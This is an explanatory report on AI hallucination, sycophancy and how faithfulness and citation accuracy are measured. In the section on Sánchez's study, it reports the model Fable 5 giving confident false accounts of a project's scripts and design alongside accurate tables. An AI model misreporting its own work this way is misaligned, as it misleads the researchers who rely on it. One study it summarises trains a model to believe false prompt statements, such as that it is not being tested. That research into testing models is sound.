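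### Training on human approval

Training on human approval could encourage sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. If raters even slightly prefer answers that accept their assumptions to answers that correct them, the model will learn to accept assumptions.

Kaur and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, agreed more with users' assumptions, and they note that training on human feedback may increase this tendency. Their own results seem to show the opposite. InstructGPT, which they describe as having had no alignment training, was the easiest to mislead, while ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had more human feedback, were harder to mislead.

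Neither result is conclusive. The models in UPHILL differ in size and many other ways, and the paper that introduced InstructGPT is about training with human feedback, so this isn't a clean comparison between models with and without it. Human raters can also reward corrections if they notice the mistake. They are more likely to notice a popular myth about vegetarians and COVID than an error in a claim they have never heard of, so approval training would probably help most with well-known falsehoods and least with thinly sourced claims. The higher agreement with made-up claims is consistent with this, but the models also had less information to help them reject those claims.

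### Does the model believe the premise?

A model that builds on a false claim may still contain signs that the claim is false. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to remove those signs. They wanted a model to treat any statement in a labelled part of its prompt as its own knowledge, because safety researchers sometimes need a model to believe something untrue, such as that nobody is testing it. They use "believe" to mean only that the model behaves as if the statement were true.

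The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before any special training, it treated the false statement as its own knowledge in only 9% of answers to simple questions. When it accepted a statement, it almost always mentioned that the information came from the prompt.

The researchers also checked whether the model internally represented false statements as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into words, including words that don't appear in its answer. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false statement than when it didn't. So the original model could use a false claim even while internally representing it as false.

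Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on news articles, textbook passages and other documents that each followed a false statement and treated it as true. With 10,000 such statements, the model treated new false statements as its own knowledge in 86% of answers. The lens now detected no more signs of falsity for false statements than for true ones. In one example, the model invented an authority to support a false statement and dismissed the truth as outdated.

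In this model, at least, accepting a premise is therefore different from believing it. A model without special training may go along with a made-up disease to be cooperative, as Baxi suggested about the invented professors. But the labelled slot made it unusually easy for the model to name its source, and the premise of an ordinary question has no label. In preliminary tests with more ordinary prompts, the small models often acted as if they believed false statements even without special training.

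Unfamiliar claims can also make a model less certain of things it got right before. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested 21 open models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They asked each model whether true statements were correct, then asked again after giving it 100 statements about either well-known fictional things, such as SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom, or newly invented ones, such as a city called Norminsk.

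The invented statements generally did more damage. After reading them, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted earlier. The statements they stopped accepting tended to be ambiguous, technical or obscure. This fits the idea that models handle familiar and unfamiliar names differently. It fits less well with the idea that models simply agree with what they read, which would not explain why they stopped accepting unrelated true statements. A hundred invented statements in a row is an extreme test, and one odd claim in a user's question may not have this effect.

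### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations predict that different changes will affect whether a model answers.

| Explanation | What should make a difference | What happened in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | How the prompt describes the value of a guess | GPT-5-mini went from declining 63.2% of questions to 1.5% when told to guess |
| Recognition | The internal signal for an unknown name | Gemma 2 2B declined nearly every question when researchers strengthened it |
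| Premise | Whether the question assumes that the thing exists | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed far more often when asked what a made-up term meant than when asked whether it existed |

Each change made a large difference, so no single explanation can account for all the results. Recognition can't explain Gemini's result in Jung and Gonen's test of made-up terms, because the model usually doubted the terms with one wording of the question but often explained the same terms with the other. Acceptance of the question's premise can explain that difference. But for made-up events and works, Gemini failed equally often with both wordings, which the premise can't explain. Those names may have seemed familiar because they combined pieces of real ones.

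Right-or-wrong scoring alone does not explain why models answer questions about made-up things. No answer about the cause of a non-existent disease can be correct, so a guess scores zero, the same as "I don't know". Scoring can explain the guess only if models learn a habit of answering from questions that have answers and apply it to questions that don't. Shi and colleagues' study, which included unanswerable questions, shows that this can happen.

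Name recognition and the question's premise don't easily explain why models agree with made-up health claims. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot agreed with about half of these claims even when the question was neutral and didn't assume that the claim was true. A signal for unknown names wouldn't help either, because "liquid-only diet" and "depression" are both familiar terms. These claims are probably closer to what people find on obscure web pages than a name like Wilson Brown is, because most weak claims are about real things.

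Post-training can encourage models to invent answers or to decline, depending on what it rewards. The scoring and approval arguments, in which it is a cause of invented answers, can therefore be right even if models also learn to decline through it, as Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest. Google included examples of refusals when it trained Gemma 2's chat models, to reduce hallucinations. When Shi and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, refusals nearly disappeared.

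## How is faithfulness to a source measured?

Researchers measure faithfulness by splitting an answer into single statements, checking each one against the source and combining the results into a score. The best-known tests use long documents that contain what the user wants to know, so we can learn little from their scores about what a model does with a claim supported only by one weak web page.

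### Scoring ten claims

An atomic claim is a single statement that someone can check on its own. The sentence "Gustave Eiffel's company built the 330-metre tower for the 1889 World's Fair" contains three, about the builder, the height and the occasion. Suppose a user gives a model a short, accurate page about the Eiffel Tower, and the model answers with ten atomic claims.

| Kind of claim | Number | On the page? | True? |
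|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, such as the tower's height | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| True but missing from the page, such as that the tower was the world's tallest structure when it opened | 2 | No | Yes |
| Invented, such as that a fire closed the tower for two years in 1911 | 2 | No | No |

Faithfulness is the share of claims that the page supports, which is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Factuality is the share that are true, which is (6 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

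The gap between faithfulness and factuality can be much wider when the source is false. An accurate summary of Thomas Germain's hot dog page would score 1.0 for faithfulness, the maximum, but could score close to zero for factuality.

Checkers also need a rule for what counts as support. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim is unfaithful if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it or can't be verified from it. This rule groups contradictions with additions, so a score of 0.6 for ten claims doesn't show how many of the four unfaithful claims are additions.

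Many benchmarks count a whole answer as unfaithful if even one claim is unsupported, rather than averaging the verdicts. The Eiffel Tower answer would score 0 under this rule.

Long answers are less likely to pass the strict rule. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The average score is then 0.95 at any length, but only about 60% of ten-claim answers (0.95¹⁰) and 36% of twenty-claim answers pass the strict rule. Chakrabarti found that unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same answers, so real pass rates would be somewhat higher for the same average. A "hallucination rate" of 10% can therefore mean either that a tenth of the claims are unsupported or that a tenth of the answers contain at least one unsupported claim, and the first is much worse.

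### From human marking to entailment models

Marking unsupported words by hand, as Maynez and colleagues did in 2020, is too slow for testing dozens of models. Common automatic scores, such as ROUGE, count how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, explain why this doesn't measure faithfulness. If the person's summary includes a detail that isn't in the article, as the BBC journalists' summaries often did, a machine's summary scores higher for including it too.

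Researchers therefore turned to models trained to recognize entailment, which estimate the probability that one text (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. To check a summary, the model takes the source as the premise and a sentence from the summary as the hypothesis. FactCC, an early example, sorted sentences into those that the source entailed and those that it didn't. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) reports that researchers first tried the idea on summaries in 2019 and found that models trained on ordinary entailment data did poorly. Researchers also trained later versions on fact-checking data.

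Faujdar and Kadvani tested an entailment model small enough to run on a laptop. They used HaluEval, a collection of correct answers and of false ones that ChatGPT wrote to sound plausible. They measured how often the model rated a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.795 on short answers to questions but only 0.567 on summaries.

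Much of the detector's failure on summaries came from cutting the source articles short. It received only the first 800 characters of each article, and the median article had 3,458. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters increased the score to 0.629. At 3,200 characters the score fell to 0.577, because the text was longer than the model was designed for.

Splitting the article into pieces and the summary into sentences worked better. The detector compared every sentence with every piece, kept the best match for each sentence and averaged the results. This raised the score to 0.683 but required about 20 times as many comparisons. A sentence that correctly combines facts from two distant paragraphs may still look unsupported, because no single piece entails it.

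On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the false answers shared more words with the source than the correct ones did. Treating higher overlap as a sign of a false answer gave a score of 0.817, better than the entailment model's. This result probably reflects how ChatGPT wrote the false answers and is not a general rule for spotting inventions. But it shows that an answer can use the source's vocabulary throughout and still be wrong.

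### Language models as judges

Most current tests use a large language model as the judge. It receives the source, the answer and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. A large model can read a whole document at once, so it can recognize a claim that draws on several parts of it. The same judges can filter answers before a user sees them.

Si and colleagues compared judges on 12 collections of labelled claims from summaries, dialogues, answers based on search results and other texts. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Their own judge, FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters. The table also shows the cost of checking about 1,200 claims.

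| Judge | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | $14.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens also explains its verdicts. To train it, Si and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for thousands of examples and discarded any explanations that came with a wrong verdict. They then rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for useful explanations. An explanation counted as useful if an ordinary Llama model of the same size reached the right verdict after reading it. Before this training, the model FaithLens is built on scored 56.3.

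FaithLens's low cost is more impressive than its lead over GPT-5.2, which is tiny and uneven. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 collections, FaithLens did better on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because GPT-5.2 did badly on one-sentence news summaries and on meeting summaries.

Splitting claims further made little difference. When GPT-4.1 first broke each claim into atomic ones, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.1 to 76.6 and GPT-5.2's fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Most of the claims were probably short already. Splitting still helps a reader see which part of an answer failed.

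### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests whether models can carry out a request using only a supplied document. It has 1,719 examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and the organizers keep 859 of them private. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. In one example, the user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for the people who do that job now.

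*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes a judging process with two phases. The judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't do what the user asked, which stops a model from scoring well by writing next to nothing. They then pass an answer only if the document supports all of it. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final score combined their verdicts to limit the bias of any one judge.

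*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests for the second version but changed the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3% on the original version, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, and 69.9% on the new one. The tested copies of the model may have differed slightly, but the change of judges is the more likely reason for the 15-point drop. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the judges are named.

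Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 74.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). An answer can also fail because it ignores part of the request, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 made something up in about a quarter of its answers.

Cheng and colleagues also asked the models factual questions that they had to answer from memory. Comparing the two sets of scores shows that being faithful to a document and knowing facts are different abilities.

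| Model | Answers that pass FACTS Grounding | Correct answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-5 mini answered few of the factual questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer about two thirds of them, but it did far better than o3 when working from a supplied document. A model's score on factual questions is therefore a poor guide to how reliably it will summarize a report.

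### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithBench

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents and detecting hallucinations, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarize articles. Scores had begun to cluster near the top, so in late 2025 it replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones. These range from a news story about panic attacks to a manual on how an electronic device starts up.

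Vectara uses its own detector, HHEM, to score each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries below 0.5. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

Gemini 3 Pro missed Vectara's top 25 but came fourth of 15 models on FACTS Grounding. The leaderboards cover different models, but Vectara's prompt may also contribute to the difference in rank. It tells models to use only the passage and not to infer anything, whereas the usual definition of entailment allows inferences a careful reader would make. A model that reasons at length may draw more conclusions, which a strict judge would count as errors. Vectara hasn't shown that this explains the difference.

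Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the detector and ends its article by recommending it to readers. The ranking may still be right, but outsiders can't rerun the test because the articles it uses are private.

Low rates like 3.3% are also hard to measure accurately. Suppose a judge catches 80% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If a model hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, the measured rate is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%, and most of the flagged summaries are faithful. If another model hallucinates in 20%, the measured rate is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 5% = 20%. The second model hallucinates ten times as often as the first, but its measured rate is only about three times as high.

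FaithBench, the test that counts "odorless" as a hallucination, deals with such doubtful cases more openly. It mainly tests detectors on difficult, human-labeled summaries from many families of models. Annotators can label content "questionable" or "benign" as well as "consistent" or "unfaithful". The benign label suits additions that readers wouldn't mind, like the remark about the Ming dynasty in the leaflet example. In most other tests, a judge would have to treat that remark the same way as the invented Apollo photograph.

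### People overlook single errors

Developers check judges against human labels, so the judges can only be as strict as the annotators. Annotators usually give one verdict for a whole summary, and researchers assume they call it faithful only if every sentence is faithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that annotators often approve a summary when most of it is right.

In one study, five open models judged every sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. The study then scored each summary in two ways, by averaging its verdicts and by taking the lowest, which is the strict rule. If people follow the strict rule, the lowest verdict should match the human label better than the average does. But the average matched it better for all five judges in two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five in the other two. With Qwen3-32B as the judge on HaluEval, for example,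 the correlation with the human label was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the lowest verdict.

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence out of eight, the lowest verdict drops to zero but the average changes little. To test this, an annotator checked 492 sentences by hand. The judges disagreed with the annotator on between 10% and 29% of them, depending on the judge and the benchmark. By the researchers' calculations, these error rates were too low to explain the pattern.

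They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" although all five judges objected to at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these from each benchmark and found that 61 of the 78 sentences the judges flagged were unsupported. Some contained invented content, and others exaggerated the source or attributed a statement to the wrong person.

The best evidence that annotators overlook errors comes from the benchmark AggreFact-Other, where all five judges objected to part of 40% of the summaries labelled faithful. The annotator agreed with them on 22 of the 28 sentences reviewed. In another benchmark, AggreFact-CNN, the judges objected to only 2%, so the size of this bias varies a lot. HaluEval is weak evidence because ChatGPT wrote its false summaries and the "faithful" ones are existing summaries of news articles, so an error in a "faithful" summary doesn't mean that an annotator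 missed it.

Lenient labels can affect the scores of judges such as FaithLens. Eleven of the 12 collections used to test it come from LLM-AggreFact, which also supplied both AggreFact benchmarks. Another team found that 9.1% of the examples in the original test collections were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label, and Si and colleagues used that team's cleaned version. If lenient labels remain, a judge that catches every small invention will lose points for disagreeing with people who missed them. Training a judge on such labels could also teach it to miss those inventions.

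Zhang and colleagues found that people also approved single sentences in which one part lacked support, so judging smaller units doesn't remove the problem. People can therefore miss an invented detail, such as a date or a dose, because it is often only a few words in an otherwise accurate sentence.

### What an average score can hide

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote financial documents for a fictional company and asked six recent models 41 questions about them. Most questions required linking several facts. For example, to decide whether a fund may buy more of an investment, a model had to find the rules in force on a certain date, the clause that limits large holdings and the fund's current value. Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection.

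The models answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when given the whole collection. Two questions were faulty, and without them the drop was statistically clear only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When they had the whole collection, 72% of the wrong answers that included a number came with a confidence of 80 or more. In the easier condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, but the grading program marked 17% of them wrong. Its stated confidence therefore wouldn't help a user find the wrong answers.

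However, some of the answers marked wrong were right. The grading program matched particular wording, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the expected answer was "$8.4 million". With a provisional correction for such mistakes, the share of confident errors falls from 72% to about 50%. None of the models declined to answer, but they had to give an answer to follow the required format, so this is little evidence of how willing they are to admit ignorance.

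One faulty answer key rewarded elaboration. It required a detail that the question hadn't asked for, and only models from three of the six companies included it. Those models gave all 12 of the answers marked correct, and models from the other three companies scored zero on that question. Sánchez found this only by having the grading checked by hand, since rerunning the program would have produced the same scores.

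Sánchez also describes an incident from September 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was helping to prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files. In the same session, it wrongly described what one of the project's scripts did and wrongly said that the study had no test of multi-step questions. It also wrote an analysis of how a hostile reviewer might attack the study, based on a design it hadn't checked. The false statements sounded as confident as the accurate ones.

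Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, checked the documents and confronted the model, which replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The documents establish the error, but the reply is poor evidence of why it happened, because a model may agree with a user's accusation just as it may agree with a false premise. A single case also can't show how often Fable 5 fabricates material.

The incident does show how averaging can hide an invention. Suppose an answer gives 40 correct figures in a table and makes three false statements about how they were produced. Its average faithfulness is 40 ÷ 43 = 93%, although everything it says about the method is wrong. The accurate figures may even make the false explanation more convincing.

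Sánchez recommends a "receipt" for every claim, a link to the exact passage in a stored file that another person can open and check. A citation alone is not enough, because the cited page may not support the claim. Researchers measure this problem with citation precision and recall. This study scored only the final answers, however, so while its scores support checking each claim, they don't show how much that would help.

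### Why these tests say little about weak sources

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard both give the model source text with plenty of information. The people who wrote the FACTS requests had to choose ones the document could answer, and the shortest of the four documents Cheng and colleagues describe is about 900 tokens. A single sentence about a disease on an obscure page leaves the model far more details to fill in.

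Both tests also tell the model not to use outside knowledge, an instruction ordinary users seldom give. Vectara's test limits each summary to a fifth of the passage's length. A summary of a 50-word page could be at most ten words, which leaves hardly any room for a made-up prevalence figure.

Vectara's prompt lets a model decline when a text is missing, unreadable or insufficient. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, but the published top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles. That requirement makes sense for a collection of full articles, because it stops models from avoiding the hard ones. In a collection of unusable pages, it would exclude models that were right to decline.

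A faithfulness score can penalize good behaviour when the source is false. Suppose a model summarizes Germain's page and adds that the ranking may be a joke and that no independent source confirms it. A strict judge would mark both remarks as unfaithful because nothing on the page supports them, but would give full marks to a summary that repeated the ranking without comment.

A few tests do use false material. PHRBench includes false passages about science and programming, and HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* includes tasks that ask models to identify false facts and contradictory premises. GPT-5 came first in the report's overall ranking for hallucination control, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind. These tasks are closer to the problem of weak sources, but a model that notices a false statement may still invent details to fill a gap in the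 evidence.

A direct test could give each model one-sentence pages about obscure diseases, some real and some invented, and ask for each disease's cause, prevalence and treatment. Researchers would need to count the claims in each answer that are not on the page and check how many are true. They would also need to record whether the answer identifies those claims as coming from another source and whether it includes a warning that the page is weak evidence.

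## Do the cited sources support what the model says?

The cited sources often don't support what the model says. Models cite papers that don't exist, link to real pages that don't contain the claim, and state a source's tentative claims with confidence. How often this happens varies greatly between systems. Even a correct citation can mislead if the cited page is weak evidence.

### Two scores for citations

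Attribution means linking a statement in an answer to the source passage that supports it. Researchers score it with two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose a chatbot writes five statements about the Eiffel Tower and cites three web pages, A, B and C.

| Statement | Pages cited | Cited pages that support it |
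|---|---|---|
| The tower is 330 metres tall | A | A |
| It went up for the 1889 World's Fair | A, B | A |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930 | B, C | B |
| Workers repaint it about every seven years | C | None |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it | None | None |

Three of the five statements have a citation that supports them, so recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Three of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%. All five statements are true, but neither score measures that.

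A model can have high precision and low recall, or the reverse. If it cited all three pages for every sentence, it would miss no support that the pages offer, but many of the citations would be useless. If its only citation were page A for the tower's height, precision would be 100% and recall 20%.

The measures grew out of a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which researchers at Google proposed in 2021. A statement meets the standard if it would be correct with "according to this source" in front of it. In 2023 a benchmark called ALCE automated the check with an entailment model. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied recall and precision to commercial search chatbots. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of newer systems, cites that study as evidence that such chatbots often cite sources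 inaccurately.

DeepTRACE measures precision, which it calls "citation accuracy", but instead of recall it uses "citation thoroughness". This is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of pairs in which a listed source supports a statement. In the audit's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate and there are ten such pairs, so its accuracy is 4 ÷ 7 and its thoroughness is 4 ÷ 10. An answer loses thoroughness if it cites only one of three listed sources that support a statement, although a reader needs only one to check it.

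### References to papers that don't exist

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) has the most detailed recent figures on invented references. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026 and had no web search. Software looked up every title the models gave in four large research indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar, and the researchers reviewed possible matches by hand.

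Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the search couldn't find. Among the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Ministral 3B had the highest rate, inventing 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined. A reference from Opus 4.8 was therefore more likely to be fake than one from Sonnet 4.5, even though Opus 4.8 gave fewer fake references overall.

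The models often got details wrong when they cited a real paper. The table shows how often five of the models named a real paper with a working identifier (a code that leads to the paper's record), and how often they then got the authors right.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct in those references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
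| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

The usual mistake was to give the correct first author and make up the rest. This looks like the slot-filling that models do with made-up diseases. Other references combined real parts that didn't belong together. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

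The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect. Of the 69 removed references, 50 were fabrications that Topaz's group had found in print, so most passages had no original paper for a model to recall. Another real paper might have supported the same claim, and a model could always decline to give a reference. But the headline rates combine these passages with the 19 that had a genuine reference, so they don't measure the chance that a reference for a well-known fact is fake.

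From those 50 passages, the researchers also found that models rarely repeat fake references already in circulation. The invented titles had little in common with the published fakes, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. In the bixonimania case, by contrast, Perplexity almost certainly copied its prevalence figure.

Whether a reference checks out may also depend on the kind of publication cited. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5's references to journal articles checked out completely, compared with 36% of its references to books.

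### Invented references in published papers

Topaz's group had already reported on fake references in the medical literature in a letter published in The Lancet in May 2026. Their software scanned 2.5 million open-access papers published since January 2023. It checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 that were probably fake, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is about one in 24,000, so most researchers evidently either don't paste in references from a model's memory or check them first.

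The rise in fabricated references is more worrying than their total number. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

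The audit can't show that language models caused the increase. Practical Neurology says the researchers also considered other explanations, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. The timing and the kind of error are consistent with language models, but paper mills could use them too. The true number of fakes is probably higher than 4,046 because the software skipped references without a PubMed identifier. The group didn't estimate how many fakes it missed. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

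### Real pages that don't contain the claim

A model with web search can cite pages it has just retrieved, so it has less need to invent them. But it can still cite a real page for a claim the page doesn't contain.

The largest study of sourcing in AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and instructed them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%.

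The full headline of EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives the rate of misrepresentation as 45%, which overstates it. That is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, including missing links, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini gave no link to any specific article or page in 42% of its answers, which prevents checking but doesn't mean that the answers were wrong.

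Other answers cited pages that didn't support them or didn't exist. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the numbers in the detailed reply weren't on either of the cited pages. Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, a German news programme, describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited Tagesschau page doesn't contain that description. The Finnish broadcaster Yle calls such references "ceremonial citations". Even with search, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced plausible links to pages that had never existed, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites.

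Gemini also often named a broadcaster in the text without using its work. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five sources came from CBC. The reviewers noted claims like this, or claims they couldn't verify, in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material, and that it followed the instruction only by naming the broadcaster. If so, Gemini would do better when people ask the same questions without that instruction.

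In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU was still using the October 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A newer British test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Fact checkers examined the answers to 22 of the questions and found that many were accurate, but the chatbots did not consistently show where their claims came from.

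SourceCheckup, a 2025 study in Nature Communications, tested whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model had retrieved its sources.

### Do research agents cite better?

Several companies sell "deep research" tools, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine search and research tools 303 questions. They used GPT-5 to split each answer into statements and to make about 80,000 judgments of whether a given page supported a given statement.

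| Tool | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a precision of 58% implies that three or four citations per answer supported their statements. Only about seven of the 30 statements counted as relevant to the question. If 97.5% of those had no support, the average answer had far less than one supported relevant statement. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the supporting citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 classified as irrelevant, such as introductions, which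 seems unlikely. The paper also gives Gemini's precision as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

On 100 examples, GPT-5's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The software also couldn't open about 15% of the pages, so a statement could look unsupported because its only good source was behind a paywall. The finding that every tool attached citations to statements the pages didn't support is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the tools.

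### Sources that make a weaker claim

Some citations lead to a page that covers the right subject but doesn't quite support the claim. For example, Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The cited page was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, and Copilot had presented his opinion as fact. Gemini said Nvidia's graphics cards were the leading choice for gamers because of their exceptional performance. Its cited source didn't support this claim, which resembles advertising.

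Another answer treated missing information as a denial. Perplexity found nothing on the site of the Georgian broadcaster 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not.

The dulaglutide summary, which left out the dose and the length of the trial, is another example. The dermatologists who cited the bixonimania preprint also overstated it. A reader who skims the source in these cases will find all the expected words and may conclude that it supports the claim.

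Audits seldom have a separate category for claims that slightly exaggerate their source. DeepTRACE's judge could answer only yes or no, so it had to count such claims as either supported or unsupported. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a third verdict, "partially supported", in its tests of summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports. Software linked each summary sentence to the passages it came from. For one of the two models, 37% of the sentences with correct links still weren't fully supported.

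### Did the model use the source it cites?

Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and cites a page with that date. The citation is correct, but the model has seen the date many times in training and may have written the sentence from memory, then picked a retrieved page that seemed to match. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They distinguish whether a cited page supports a claim from whether the model relied on that page to write it.

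If a model writes a claim first and looks for a source later, a reader who opens the cited page and finds the claim there loses nothing. The practice matters more to someone who can't check every link, because the model will probably do the same when its memory is wrong, and the closest page it finds on the subject then won't contain the claim. That would produce ceremonial citations like those Yle described, though nobody has shown that it caused them. One of Gemini's answers in the news study suggests that it sometimes works from memory. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini answered and added that such a well-known fact didn't need a link to NOS.

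The direct way to find out whether a model used a passage is to remove it and run the model again, which researchers call ablation. If the model's chance of writing "1889" is 99% with the passage and 98% without it, the passage made little difference. If its chance of giving a certain prevalence for an obscure disease falls from 70% to 1%, the figure came from the passage. Ablation can fail when two passages contain the same fact, because removing one changes nothing while the other is still there. Removing many combinations of passages solves this, but the model has to run again for each combination.

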